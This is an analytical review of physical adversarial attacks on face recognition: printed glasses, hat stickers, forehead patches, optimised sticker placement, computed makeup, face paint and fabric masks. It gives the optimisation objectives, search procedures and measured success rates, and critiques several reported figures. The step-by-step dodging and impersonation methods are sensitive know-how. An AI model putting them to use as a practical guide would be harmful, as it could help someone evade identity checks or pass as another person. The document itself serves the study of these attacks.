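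Some of the new patterns were much more convincing than the average. Participants marked the top 14% of those designed for printing as real at least 60% of the time, as they did the top half of the real patterns. An attacker can generate many patterns and choose one that looks good, although the best-looking pattern may not be the most effective.

The participants judged flat pictures of frames and knew that some came from an algorithm. A guard sees a person wearing glasses with printed paper on them and usually has no reason to suspect anything, so we can't estimate from this study how often a guard would notice.

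### Frames that work for many wearers

The attacks described so far need photos of the wearer and a separate design for each person. Sharif and colleagues also trained generators on photos of many people at once, so that someone not in those photos could wear the resulting frames to dodge recognition. When the group was large and varied, the patterns stopped looking like real glasses, so they sorted people into clusters of about ten with similar embeddings and trained a generator for each cluster.

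Researchers designed frames using 100 of 143 people and tested them on the other 43. At least one frame in a set of ten let the wearer avoid recognition for 92% of these people on the VGG network and 94% on the OpenFace network. When only five people were used to design a set of five frames, more than half of the others could still avoid recognition.

These figures depend on choosing the right one of ten frames, and a wearer without access to the network would not know which to put on. The test was also purely digital and used one photo per person. Participants in the observer study marked these patterns as real only 38% of the time.

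### Adding faint noise to the frames

Later work by Singh and colleagues combines the frame with the faint kind of change that had failed on paper. Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Face De-Identification*, a survey of ways to hide identity in images, report that the combination of a patch with imperceptible noise over the whole face raised success in both white-box and black-box attacks. In the notation used earlier, the altered image is

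(1 − M) · (x + δ) + M · p

where p is the visible pattern on the frame and δ the faint noise on everything else. The noise lets the attacker use the 93% or so of the image that a frame leaves untouched.

Glasses can't put this noise on the wearer's cheeks and forehead. The combination is more plausible where an attacker can submit a digital photo, for example at enrolment, because they could hide the noise in the stored photo and wear only the frame in front of the camera. Its success rate is therefore not comparable with that of glasses alone.

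Singh and colleagues also changed the smoothness penalty, total variation, by delaying it and applying it with a threshold. The 2016 objective applies all its terms from the first step. Delaying the penalty lets the search find an effective pattern first and smooth it afterwards. According to Wei and colleagues, this helps the search converge.

### Does the method fail on stronger models?

VGG and OpenFace are old networks, and Wang and colleagues write that the 2016 glasses were not effective against state-of-the-art models. The paper they cite as the demonstration, *ADVHAT*, does not show this, because Komkov and Petiushko did not test any glasses. They attacked ArcFace, a stronger and more recent network, with a sticker on a hat. About the glasses, they say only that the method targeted an earlier generation of models, required cutting out a complicated shape and worked under fixed conditions.

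Independent work on the glasses does not settle the question either. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) used the same frames as the 2016 work for digital dodging attacks, but on a VGG classifier trained to recognize ten people.

Pautov, Melnikov and colleagues (2019) provide more direct evidence in *On adversarial patches*, where they attacked ArcFace with printed glasses. Like the 2016 method, theirs used several photos of the wearer and a total variation penalty, but it worked on embeddings instead of a list of names. They used shades of grey because printing and photographing had distorted the colours too much. Before the attack, the wearer's similarity was between 0.65 and 0.70 to their own reference and below 0.30 to the target. The table shows the average similarities with the pattern on.

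| Photos | Similarity to wearer | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|
| 14 photos used in the design, pattern added digitally | 0.041 | 0.648 |
| 3 new photos, pattern added digitally | 0.317 | 0.451 |
| 5 new photos, printed glasses | 0.305 | 0.363 |

The attack appeared very strong on the 14 photos used to design the pattern. Much of the effect disappeared on new photos even before printing, so the pattern had been fitted too closely to the original photos. Printing further reduced the similarity to the target but hardly changed the similarity to the wearer.

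Whether the printed glasses succeeded depends on the threshold. At 0.37, the value given earlier for other recent models at a false match rate of one in 10,000, the average photo would not match the wearer and would narrowly miss matching the target. At 0.30, the value for one in 1,000, it would match both people. Pautov and colleagues count the attack on ArcFace as a success because the target scored higher than the wearer, but this result comes from only five photos.

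In *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022), researchers used an image generator to alter digital images of faces until ArcFace matched them to a photo of someone else. Changes to the glasses were especially effective, but such a generator can also alter the rest of the face, so this is weaker evidence about printed frames.

The claim that the method fails on stronger models is therefore unproven, but the ArcFace result suggests that impersonation with glasses became harder. Pautov and colleagues also found that the size of the frame was crucial. They used one 16.5 centimetres wide and 6.4 centimetres high, which is more noticeable than ordinary glasses and so loses some of what made glasses attractive for the attack.

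## What do stickers, hats and forehead patches show about newer models?

Most of the glasses attacks targeted networks that choose from a short list of names. Against a system that compares embeddings, the attacker has to change a similarity score instead, and the target does not have to appear in the training data, because one photo is enough to compute their embedding.

Several of the experiments below attack ArcFace, a model named after its training method, which adds a fixed margin to the angle between a photo's embedding and the direction that represents the correct person. To offset this penalty, the network must pack the embeddings of each person's photos closer together, which leaves wider gaps between people for an impersonator to cross.

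### A sticker on a hat

Komkov and Petiushko attacked a 100-layer ArcFace network with a rectangular colour print stuck to a hat. They had full access to the network and minimised

loss = similarity(f(x_adv), f(x_self)) + 0.0001 × TV(p)

Here x_self is an ordinary photo of the wearer, and TV is the smoothness penalty from the glasses attack. The formula includes no target, so the attack is for dodging only. Someone else in the gallery often scores higher than the wearer, but the wearer cannot choose who. The 2023 survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* also describes the attack as lowering the wearer's similarity to their own identity.

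A flat print changes shape on a hat, so the program has to predict how it will look. It first bends the sticker around the head along a parabola, z = a × x′², where x′ is the distance to the side and z the distance backwards. Paper does not stretch, so a point x centimetres from the centre of the flat sticker must still be x centimetres from it along the curve:

x = ∫ from 0 to x′ of √(1 + 4a²u²) du

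With a = 0.05, for example, each edge of a sticker 20 centimetres wide ends up 8.9 centimetres to the side of its centre and 4 centimetres behind it. The program then tilts the sticker, places it on a photo of 600 by 600 pixels and shrinks the aligned face to the 112 by 112 pixels that ArcFace takes. Pasting the sticker directly onto the small image would make the colours at its edges wrong, because shrinking a real photo blends the sticker with its surroundings.

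Nobody knows the exact bend and tilt in advance, so the program varies them slightly and averages the gradients, as in expectation over transformation. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition*, Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021) later modelled more of these variations and introduced them gradually, from easy to hard.

Komkov and Petiushko tested the printed stickers on ten people aged 5 to 36, facing the camera in even light. Adding the sticker to a plain hat lowered the similarity to the wearer's reference photo by more than 0.5 in most cases, and only one person still scored above 0.2. The two people with smaller drops were children under ten, whose scores were already lower with the plain hat.

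The researchers gave no success rate because it would depend on the threshold for a match. In one public identification test, ArcFace's threshold ranged from 0.328 at a false alarm rate of one in 10 to 0.823 at one in 1,000. Nine of the ten wearers scored below 0.328, so they would go unrecognized at any of these thresholds. But the strictest threshold is a poor test of the sticker, because ordinary photos can fail it too. In the glasses experiment by Pautov and colleagues, the wearer's ordinary photos scored only 0.65 to 0.70 on the same network.

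Four of the ten people then wore the same stickers in eight head positions and three kinds of lighting. The similarities rose, but the attack still worked. It was strongest when the wearer leaned forward, which showed the camera more of the sticker, and weakened as the wearer raised their head. Komkov and Petiushko call this test set too small for firm conclusions. They also ran the photos of all ten people through other published networks with different designs and training data. The stickers still lowered the similarity, but by less. Later papers, such as *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), present patches designed to work across models.

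### Grey patches on the forehead and nose

Komkov and Petiushko calculated how a sticker bends, whereas Pautov and colleagues measured it. Pautov's team printed a chessboard, attached it to the wearer's face, took photos from several angles and marked the corners of the squares. The program could use these marks to replace every square in each photo with the matching piece of the pattern. Besides the glasses described earlier, the team tried grey patches on the forehead and nose, and two team members acted as attackers.

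The forehead patch measured 14 by 5 centimetres. In three photos of the printed patch, the average similarity was 0.323 to the wearer and 0.391 to the target, both slightly higher than with the glasses. At a threshold of 0.37, a photo with this average similarity to the target would just be accepted as the target. The difference from the glasses is about as large as the uncertainty in the averages, so there are too few photos to tell which object works better.

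The forehead patch produced a closer match to the target on new photos than on the four photos used to design it. The similarity averaged 0.221 on the design photos but was 0.421 on new photos with the patch added digitally. An attack normally does best on its design photos, and Pautov and colleagues do not explain the reversal.

The nose patch worked digitally but failed when printed. It measured about 8.4 by 4.2 centimetres, half the area of the forehead patch, but a larger printed version also failed. A patch placed lower on the face did not work even digitally.

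### Three small stickers

Shen, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World*, spread the pattern over three small stickers. Their white-box method, FaceAdv, trains a generator that colours each sticker and cuts it into a shape, such as a circle or hexagon, so that its corners don't cover the eyes. A discriminator checks the shapes but not the colours. Shen and colleagues also tried to make the stickers look like cartoon characters or flags, but every attempt failed.

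The program simulates stickers on a face by estimating the face's 3D shape and the lighting from a photo, then bending and shading the stickers to match.

The researchers attacked ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet. These networks produce embeddings, but the researchers added a classifier that had to choose one of 153 people. The experiment therefore tested newer networks on the older task of classification, without a match threshold.

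Volunteers wore the printed stickers and faced straight ahead, 50 centimetres from a camera. The researchers also reproduced the 2019 glasses attack by Sharif and colleagues for comparison.

| Network | Dodging, stickers | Dodging, glasses | Impersonation, stickers | Impersonation, glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 75% | 50% | 4.17% | 0% |
| CosFace | 100% | 50% | 29.17% | 0% |
| FaceNet | 100% | 62.5% | 54.17% | 0% |

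These results support the suspicion that impersonation with glasses became harder on stronger networks, although they come from researchers promoting a rival method. The stickers were also much less effective when printed. When added digitally, they achieved impersonation in 63% of photos on ArcFace, 89% on CosFace and 95% on FaceNet.

Shen and colleagues define the physical rates as shares of video frames, with about 110 frames from each of ten volunteers. But nearly all the rates are multiples of 1/8 or 1/24, which would be unlikely with so many frames. They would fit a test of eight wearers with three targets each, in which each video counted as a single success or failure. In that case, the ArcFace impersonation rate of 4.17% would be one success in 24.

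That rate rose to 29.17% when wearers turned their heads 20 degrees so that the side with most of the stickers faced the camera. The dodging success rate on ArcFace fell from 87.5% at 30 centimetres to 37.5% at 70 centimetres, and from 75% to 50% when the researchers dimmed the light from 130 to 30 lux. On the other two networks, it stayed at 100% at every distance and light level tested.

Larger stickers were much more effective. In digital impersonation tests on ArcFace, the success rate rose from 17% with stickers 80 pixels wide to 57% with stickers 100 pixels wide, which cover 56% more area.

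### Choosing where to put an ordinary sticker

An attacker can also keep the pattern fixed and search for the best place to put it. In *Adversarial Sticker*, Wei, Guo and Yu (2021) did this with ordinary cartoon stickers. The attacker doesn't need to print these, so how accurately a printer reproduces colours doesn't matter, and people may find them less suspicious than a patch of coloured noise.

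The researchers first tried one sticker at every permitted position on 2,000 photos. The positions that fooled FaceNet clustered together on about 97% of the faces for which any position worked. A search can therefore start from a fairly good position and look nearby. The method, a form of differential evolution, needs only the names and scores that the target model returns. For dodging, it works as follows:

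1. The program picks 120 random combinations of position and angle, pastes the sticker in software and asks the model for the wearer's score in each case.
2. It ranks the combinations by how low that score is. If the best one already makes the model return another name, the search stops.
3. It creates some new combinations by taking the best one and adding half the difference between two others.
4. It creates the rest by trying the eight neighbouring positions around each of the better combinations and keeping the best neighbour.
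5. It compares each new combination with an old one, keeps the better of the two and returns to step 2, for up to 30 rounds.

Suppose the best combination is at column 40 and row 30 with an angle of 10 degrees, and the two others are at (60, 22) with 30 degrees and (50, 30) with 10 degrees. Subtracting the last from the second gives a difference of 10 columns, −8 rows and 20 degrees. Adding half of that difference to the best combination gives a new candidate at (45, 26) with 20 degrees.

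Once the runner-up's score comes close to the wearer's, the program also starts to raise the runner-up's score. This helps because the attack succeeds as soon as any other name comes first.

Digital dodging with the most effective sticker worked on 76% of LFW photos for a FaceNet classifier, 70% for CosFace and 64% for SphereFace, after about 480 to 630 queries on average. Trying every position at 30 different angles raised these rates by only three or four percentage points, so for roughly a fifth to a third of the photos, that sticker did not work anywhere on the permitted parts of the face.

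Wei and colleagues also replaced the classifier with a search for the most similar embedding. With the same sticker, FaceNet's dodging rate dropped from 76% to 44% on the LFW dataset but only from 82% to 75% on CelebA, so the benefit of comparing embeddings varied a lot. Attacks on a commercial service succeeded 39% to 46% of the time. The search had no match threshold, and in the impersonation tests on classifiers, the target was always the classifier's second choice, the easiest person to imitate.

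In the physical test, nine people turned their heads while wearing stickers in the calculated positions. The attack worked in 82% to 98% of video frames, depending on the person and network. When the program did not account for the curve of the face, the rates were only 33% to 60%. The researchers describe these results as covering "some subjects", so they may leave out people for whom no position worked.

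Wei and colleagues report that their stickers did far better than hats or glasses, which fooled FaceNet on only 29% and 21% of photos. But they had designed the hat and glasses patterns using other models, whereas the sticker search could query the target model hundreds of times per photo.

### Searching for pattern and place together

The best pattern for a patch depends on where the patch is placed. In a follow-up, *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022) found that patterns designed for one position worked only in a small area around it, so they searched for pattern and position together.

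They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to repeat those with higher rewards. In each round, a neural network generates five combinations of settings, each with a position, a step size and a weight for each of several surrogate models. For each combination, the program uses the surrogates to design a pattern, pastes it onto the photo and submits the result to the target model, which returns a score that serves as the reward.

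This method needs few queries because the program searches over a handful of settings instead of the 2,250 colour values in a patch of 25 by 30 pixels. Successful dodging attacks on FaceNet took 11 queries on average. Another method, which kept the position fixed and estimated the effect of individual pixels, took 1,972 and succeeded less often.

The target system again returned the most similar of 5,752 people, without a threshold. The software columns below give shares of photos, and the printed columns give shares of video frames with the wearer facing the camera.

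| Target | Dodging, software | Impersonation, software | Dodging, printed | Impersonation, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 96.65% | 72.83% | 100% | 83.33% |
| ArcFace (34 layers) | 72.86% | 50.28% | 75.29% | 65.08% |
| CosFace (50 layers) | 62.50% | 40.08% | 61.95% | 46.71% |
| Commercial service | 52.19% | 37.56% | 33.16% | 25.23% |

Several success rates are higher for printed patches than in software because the researchers printed only patches that had already worked in software. They don't report how many people wore the patches. On FaceNet, printed dodging patches still worked in 92% of frames when the wearer's head was turned 25 degrees, but in only 36% at 45 degrees. Changes in lighting hardly affected the success rate for dodging on FaceNet but halved the rate for impersonation, to 41%.

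A misplaced patch is also less effective. In software tests, shifting it by five pixels lowered the dodging success rate from 97% to 79% on FaceNet and from 72% to 53% on a 50-layer ArcFace.

A third project, *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches* (Wei, Ruan and colleagues, 2023), mapped the positions where a sticker works instead of searching for a single one. It tried a fixed sticker all over 100 LFW faces against four face classifiers trained by different methods. The exact positions that worked differed between classifiers, but the regions overlapped on every face.

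Their method, DOPatch, trains a network to turn a face photo into a probability distribution p over placements θ, where θ consists of the position and angle:

maximise over p: average over θ drawn from p of [loss(θ) − λ × log p(θ)]

The loss is high where the sticker fools the model. The second term rewards spreading out the probability, since otherwise the program could put it all on a single spot. The distribution is a mix of several bell curves because a face can have several separate weak regions. The attacker learns this distribution on a surrogate model, then starts from it when querying the real target. Wei and colleagues report that this makes the attack more effective and requires fewer queries.

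### Which parts of the face matter most?

The area around the eyebrows seems to matter most. When Komkov and Petiushko let the program move the hat sticker, the program always moved it down towards the eyes, so the wearers pulled their hats down as far as possible. Pautov and colleagues got better impersonation results when the forehead patch was closer to the eyebrows.

Shen and colleagues compared all ten ways to place three stickers on five spots: the two brow ridges, the bridge of the nose and the two folds between nose and mouth. The best placement differed by network but always included at least one brow ridge. On FaceNet, it was both brow ridges and the bridge of the nose.

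In the joint search by Wei and colleagues, 81% to 83% of patches ended up between the eyebrows or on the forehead, depending on the network. The cartoon stickers were more evenly spread, with 24% to 29% of successful positions between the eyebrows and about 40% on the two cheeks. But the cheeks are much larger than the area between the eyebrows, so these shares understate how sensitive that area is.

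Both searches excluded the eyes, nose and mouth to avoid disturbing liveness checks, so they cannot show whether those features matter even more.

The patches may work partly by giving the network a false facial feature, in addition to hiding a real one. Komkov and Petiushko's stickers looked like raised eyebrows. When Wei and colleagues kept a patch in one position near an eye and optimised only its pattern, the result resembled an eye of a different shape.

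### Would a plain sticker work as well?

None of these experiments has a published result for a blank sticker of the same size in the same place. The hat experiment has the closest substitute, a plain hat, which already hides the forehead. The further fall in similarity of about 0.5 must therefore come from the sticker, although an ordinary bright print might have caused part of it. Komkov and Petiushko photographed each person with a white sticker on the hat to work out how the sticker bent, but did not report the similarity for those photos.

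A well-placed cartoon sticker on bare skin can sometimes prevent recognition, even with an ordinary picture on it. In the 2022 comparison by Wei and colleagues, optimising only the sticker's position achieved digital dodging on 49% of photos for FaceNet, 35% for ArcFace and 43% for CosFace. Optimising the pattern as well raised these rates to 97%, 72% and 63%. If the stickers were of similar size, the pattern explains the increase, which was roughly a doubling for FaceNet and ArcFace and less for CosFace.

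The 100% dodging rates of Shen and colleagues may therefore be partly due to the mere presence of three coloured shapes on the face. This is less likely to explain their impersonation results, because they chose the targets at random and an arbitrary sticker would rarely make someone look like one particular stranger.

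## Can makeup hide a person or pass them off as someone else?

Security staff often ask people to take off hats and glasses but are less likely to object to makeup. Bold face paint may stop the software from finding a face. Makeup designed with the help of a machine-learning model may lower the wearer's similarity to their own stored photo or raise their similarity to a chosen person. A look that achieves one of these three effects may not help with the others.

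### Face paint that hides a face from the detector

The artist Adam Harvey created CV Dazzle (short for "computer vision dazzle") in 2010 as his master's thesis at New York University. He based it on the high-contrast shapes that the British painted on ships in the First World War to confuse observers about the ships' size and direction. Harvey explains in *CV Dazzle* that the bold makeup patterns defeated Viola-Jones, a face detector in wide use at the time, by disrupting the contrasts it looked for. If the detector finds no face, the recognition network has no image to compare.

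The project's website, *Computer Vision Dazzle Camouflage*, warns that the look it shows does not work against detectors based on deep neural networks. It also advises against copying the looks, because each one suits a particular algorithm and face. In 2020 Harvey added two looks aimed at recognition by neural networks.

### Natural makeup in a corridor

Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, tried to prevent recognition with makeup that nobody would notice. They designed it on FaceNet as a surrogate model and tested it on a 100-layer ArcFace network, which makes it a black-box attack. The method has four steps:

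1. A program takes a frontal photo of the participant and calculates how strongly each part of the face influences the match. It displays the result as a heatmap.
2. The researchers add makeup to the most influential region with a selfie app. They use only everyday colours and ordinary techniques, such as eye shadow, blush, lipstick, contouring and reshaped eyebrows.
3. The program checks whether FaceNet still matches the photo to the participant. If it does, the process repeats from the first step with the made-up photo. If it doesn't, the researchers stop, which keeps the makeup light.
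4. A makeup artist copies the design onto the participant's face.

The heatmap comes from the gradient of

L = max(0, ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + 0.8)

where a is the photo under alteration, p another photo of the participant and n a photo of a randomly chosen other person. L falls as the altered photo moves away from the participant's other photos and towards the stranger's. If the squared distances are 1.8 to the stranger and 0.6 to the participant, L is 2.0. If makeup changes them to 1.6 and 1.2, L drops to 1.2. In the glasses attacks, the gradient set the colour of every pixel. Here it only shows where to put the makeup, and a person chooses the colours.

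Ten women and ten men aged 20 to 28 took part. The researchers enrolled two photos of each participant, along with everyone in the LFW collection. Each participant then walked down a corridor past two cameras three times, once without makeup, once with the computed makeup, and once with random natural makeup of similar or greater intensity. The random makeup served as a control, and the sticker experiments lacked this kind of control.

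In the digital test, ArcFace recognised all 20 participants with random makeup and none with the computed makeup. The table shows how often the system recognised participants in the corridor, as an average share of the frames with a detected face.

| Participants | No makeup | Random makeup | Computed makeup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 42.61% | 31.69% | 0.90% |
| Men | 52.53% | 35.78% | 1.53% |
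| All | 47.57% | 33.73% | 1.22% |

With the computed makeup, the system never recognised 12 of the 20 participants, and the highest rate for anyone was 5.22%.

In October 2026, The Indian Express quoted Ben-Gurion University's claim that the makeup fooled some systems "with a success rate as high as 98 percent". The paper does not contain this figure, which probably comes from subtracting 1.22% from 100%. The result is the share of frames, not people, in which the system found a face but did not recognise it. That share was already about 52% without makeup and 66% with random makeup, so the makeup being tested accounts for only part of the 98%.

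The makeup still has a large effect. The system raised an alert only after recognising someone in seven frames, and the cameras recorded ten frames per second. If the seven frames need not be consecutive, the average rates imply an alert after about 1.5 seconds for a bare face, 2.1 seconds with random makeup and 57 seconds with the computed makeup. Walking past a camera usually takes much less than 57 seconds.

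The low rate for bare faces suggests the system was easy to dodge. The researchers set the threshold at a cosine distance of 0.42. If this is the largest distance that counts as a match, as their formula implies, a match needs a similarity of at least 0.58. That is much stricter than the 0.37 given earlier for other recent models, and a stricter threshold makes dodging easier.

### Eye shadow for impersonation

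*Adv-Makeup* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses makeup for impersonation instead. A generator draws eye shadow, changing only the area around the eyes, and a discriminator compares the result with real eye makeup, much as in the later glasses attack. The generator also learns to raise the wearer's similarity to the target.

Pasting the new eye region onto the face would leave a visible edge, so a blending step makes the differences between neighbouring pixels continue smoothly across the border. This step also uses a separate image network to match the eye shadow's colours and texture to the rest of the photo.

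Yin and colleagues used meta-learning with three surrogate models to make the eye shadow work on unseen networks. In each round, the program makes a trial update to the generator using two of the models, then checks whether the updated generator also fools the third. The final update uses both results, which favours changes that help fool a model left out of the trial update.

The researchers tested the digital version on a fourth network each time. The table gives the share of 1,000 wearer-target pairs in which the altered photo passed for the target. "Makeup photos" are from a collection of high-quality, mostly frontal portraits.

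| Unseen network | Makeup photos, eye shadow | Makeup photos, glasses | LFW, eye shadow | LFW, glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 23.25% | 8.05% | 7.59% | 2.77% |
| IRSE50 | 59.06% | 28.91% | 17.16% | 12.15% |
| FaceNet | 33.17% | 14.33% | 5.98% | 3.26% |
| MobileFace | 63.74% | 34.35% | 22.03% | 12.36% |

Meta-learning contributed little to these results. Simply training on all three surrogates at once gave rates only 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points lower.

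The thresholds allowed a false match rate of one in 100, which is 10,000 times the rate in NIST's border-photo tests. Far fewer of these photos would therefore pass at a border gate. The makeup photos also seem to be an easy test. A simple one-step attack against MobileFace had a 32% success rate on them, compared with 5% on LFW, so many of the pairs may have been close to the threshold before the attack.

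For the physical test, Yin and colleagues printed the eye shadow as temporary tattoos instead of using cosmetics, and 20 people stuck these around their eyes. The targets were 20 people from the makeup photos, and the attacks were tested on two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft. The tattoos succeeded more often than printed hats and glasses, and they held up better when wearers turned their heads. The results are given as curves of the success rate at different confidence scores, so there is no single rate to compare with other experiments. The test is also closer to the sticker attacks than to makeup, because a printer can reproduce details that a person with a brush would miss.

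### Copying a design by hand

Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Real-World Adversarial Examples Involving Makeup Application*, designed full-face makeup that could tolerate mistakes in how it was applied. They used two generators, one to add makeup to a photo and one to remove it. Removing the makeup must roughly restore the original photo, which discourages the first generator from changing the face itself.

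The program blurs each photo of a face with makeup before passing it to the recognition model. Blurring spreads a sharp line of eyeliner over the neighbouring pixels, so a design that depends on the line's exact position no longer works. The generator therefore has to find designs that still work when blurred, and these should also work when someone applies the makeup a little unsteadily.

The target was a VGG classifier trained to distinguish eight laboratory colleagues, and the researchers had full access to it. In the dodging test, the makeup on the attacker's face visibly differed from the digital design, but the classifier did not correctly identify him in any video frame. It misidentified him as one particular colleague in 34% of the frames.

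This result supports the idea that an attack can work even when the makeup is applied imprecisely, but the test did not include ordinary makeup. The classifier had learned the eight faces from photos without makeup, so heavy makeup of any kind might have confused it. The impersonation results are even harder to interpret, because the text gives 84% and 96% as the attack's accuracy on two versions of the classifier, while a figure caption gives the same numbers as the rate at which the attacker was recognised as himself.

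*ImU* (An, Yao and colleagues, 2023) took a different approach to impersonation, using StyleGAN, an image generator that builds a face from a list of numbers called a latent vector. Changing this vector in a suitable direction can alter the eyebrows, lips or skin tone while leaving the person recognisable.

The program first finds latent vectors w₁, w₂ and so on that reproduce photos of the attacker in different poses. It then searches for a single change d that works for all of them:

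minimise over d: average over i of loss(G(wᵢ + d))

Here G is the generator, and the loss is low when the recognition model identifies the face as the target. A limit on each entry of d keeps the result looking natural.

A cosmetology student applied the makeup. A VGG network that recognizes about 2,600 people classified the attacker wearing it as the target in all four photos, which showed different poses, with confidence scores between 0.83 and 0.99. A threshold strict enough to reject 40% of the target's own photos would still have accepted all four attack photos. Printed glasses, which An and colleagues reproduced for comparison, failed in every photo.

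The researchers also attacked Clarifai, a commercial service where customers can train their own classifier. One of the paper's authors worked there. They trained a classifier on eight people and could see only its confidence scores, so they used a genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly varies the most successful changes. In four photos of the attacker, the target's score was between 0.005 and 0.032 without makeup and between 0.92 and 0.98 with it.

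These are the clearest results for impersonation with real cosmetics, but they come from a few photos and from closed-set classifiers, one with only eight names. In the digital tests on larger classifiers, the researchers chose targets from the 20 names that the network already ranked as most likely for the attacker. They also tested networks that compare embeddings, but the published evidence for those is mainly digital.

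### Painted stripes and chevrons

Each computed design so far is made for one wearer. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern that anyone could paint on. Their program overlays stripes or chevrons on many faces at 40% opacity, then uses the gradient to adjust their width, angle and colours to lower similarity. Because there are so few settings, two people can paint roughly the same pattern.

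The researchers first used ChatGPT's image generator to add the patterns to photos more realistically. They then painted the patterns on 20 volunteers with water-based paint and paint sticks, which took 5 to 10 minutes per pattern. They took 1,120 photos of the volunteers in five poses and at two distances. The table shows how accurately the networks matched photos of the same person.

| Pattern | Generated images, ten networks | Painted faces, ten networks | Painted faces, FaceNet | Painted faces, 100-layer network |
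|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Random | 88.0% | 94.9% | 90.8% | 98.4% |
| Optimised chevrons | 26.2% | 80.2% | 48.7% | 95.0% |
| Optimised stripes | 69.3% | 82.8% | 62.3% | 95.5% |

The FaceNet column is for the version trained on the VGGFace2 dataset, the more vulnerable of the two tested. The chevrons made recognition fail about three quarters of the time on the generated images, but only about a fifth of the time on real faces. Optimisation still helped, because the random pattern caused a failure only about one time in 20. Even when the similarity score stayed above the threshold, the paint lowered it, so the paint might cause more failures on poor photos.

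In the corridor experiment, Guetta and colleagues nearly eliminated recognition by a 100-layer network, whereas the chevrons left a network of similar design 95% accurate. Part of the difference may be that they designed the makeup for each person, but the conditions also differed, and conditions affect how many matches the same makeup prevents. For example, if a match requires a score of 0.58 and a bare face scores between 0.48 and 0.68 on corridor video, makeup that lowers every score by 0.1 would prevent almost all matches. The same makeup would prevent none on sharp, evenly lit photos if the bare face scored between 0.75 and 0.95 on them.

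Several volunteers told the researchers that their phones' Face ID had not recognised them with the paint on. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest phones may use especially strict thresholds. These reports are anecdotal, and they concern people locked out of their own phones.

### Can protesters use improvised face paint?

On October 11, 2026, the Indian actor Richa Chadha posted advice on X for protesters being filmed without their consent. She suggested drawing an extra eye or pair of lips, painting camouflage colours on the skin and covering the eyebrows with concealer.

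Extra facial features resemble HyperFace, a pattern of decoy faces that Harvey designed in 2015. Harvey says the published patterns work only against the Viola-Jones detector and are no longer useful as camouflage. Even a successful decoy would only add a false face for the software to process, and the protester's real face could still be in the picture.

Unoptimised camouflage colours are closest to the random pattern in the Luxembourg experiment by Borsukiewicz and colleagues. That pattern lowered average accuracy from 99.5% to 94.9%. Camouflage colours could help more on a distant or blurred face. There is a better reason to cover the eyebrows with concealer, because the area around them was especially influential in the sticker experiments, but none of the makeup experiments tested concealer on its own.

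The Indian Express points out that such makeup also makes the wearer highly conspicuous to people. Borsukiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that covering the face would usually be simpler and give stronger anonymity than their paint. They see the paint as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive.

A protester may also be on camera for much longer than someone walking down a corridor. One minute of video at ten frames per second contains 600 frames. If random makeup worked as well as it did in Guetta and colleagues' tests, the software would recognise the wearer in about 200 of them.

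## What do printed fabric masks and 3D-printed masks add?

A mask can cover more of the face than glasses or stickers, and a 3D-printed one can change the shape of the face as well as its colours. A realistic mask copies the victim's face as closely as possible, so matching it to the victim is the correct answer, as it would be for a photo. The attacker doesn't need a recognition model to design it. An adversarial mask has a pattern or shape that a program has optimised against a recognition model. It need not look like the victim to a person, and a mask for dodging has no victim.

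Some impersonation masks fall in between, because the program starts with a copy of part of the victim's face and then alters it. To judge such a mask, we need to know how well the unaltered copy would have worked.

### One pattern for every wearer

During the COVID-19 pandemic, people could cover half their face in public without attracting attention. *Adversarial Mask* (Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues, 2021) describes a dodging pattern for a fabric face mask. Most earlier glasses and stickers were designed for one wearer, but this pattern was meant to work for anyone.

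To predict how a flat pattern will look on different faces, the program uses a UV map, which is a flat chart of the face's surface. Each point on the chart always stands for the same spot on a face, such as the tip of the nose, just as a point on a world map always stands for the same place. The program adds the mask to a photo in four steps:

1. A neural network estimates from the photo where each point of the chart lies in three dimensions.
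2. The program uses these positions to transfer the face and the mask to the chart.
3. It shifts and rotates the mask a little and varies its brightness and contrast, because real masks slip and lighting changes.
4. It combines the mask with the face and converts the result back into an ordinary photo.

The gradient can pass through all these steps. The objective is

minimise over p: average over x of (similarity(f(A(x, p)), e_x) + 1)/2 + 0.1 × TV(p)

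Here A(x, p) is photo x with mask pattern p on the face, e_x is the stored embedding of the person in the photo, and TV is the smoothness penalty from the glasses attack. Adding 1 and halving puts the similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. The team used five photos each of 50 women and 50 men. Averaging over these people keeps the pattern from depending on one person's features.

The finished patterns resembled the lower half of a man's face, even when Zolfi and colleagues used only photos of women. The team therefore also tested masks printed with an ordinary male or female lower face, to see whether any printed nose and mouth would work.

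### Thirty people in a corridor

Fifteen women and fifteen men each walked along a corridor in front of a network camera once for each row of the table. The test was white-box, because the system used the same 100-layer ArcFace network that the team had used to design the pattern. The table shows how often the system recognised the wearer, as a share of the frames with a detected face.

| Worn on the face | Frames recognised |
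|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.83% |
| Blue disposable mask | 53.04% |
| Mask with random colours | 54.76% |
| Mask with a man's lower face | 30.85% |
| Mask with a woman's lower face | 28.36% |
| Adversarial mask, fabric | 5.72% |
| Adversarial mask, paper | 4.61% |

A plain mask lowered the recognition rate by about 22 percentage points. Printing a face on the mask lowered it by about another 23 points, and using the optimised pattern lowered it by 24 more. Hiding the lower face and showing a false one therefore account for about two thirds of the total drop.

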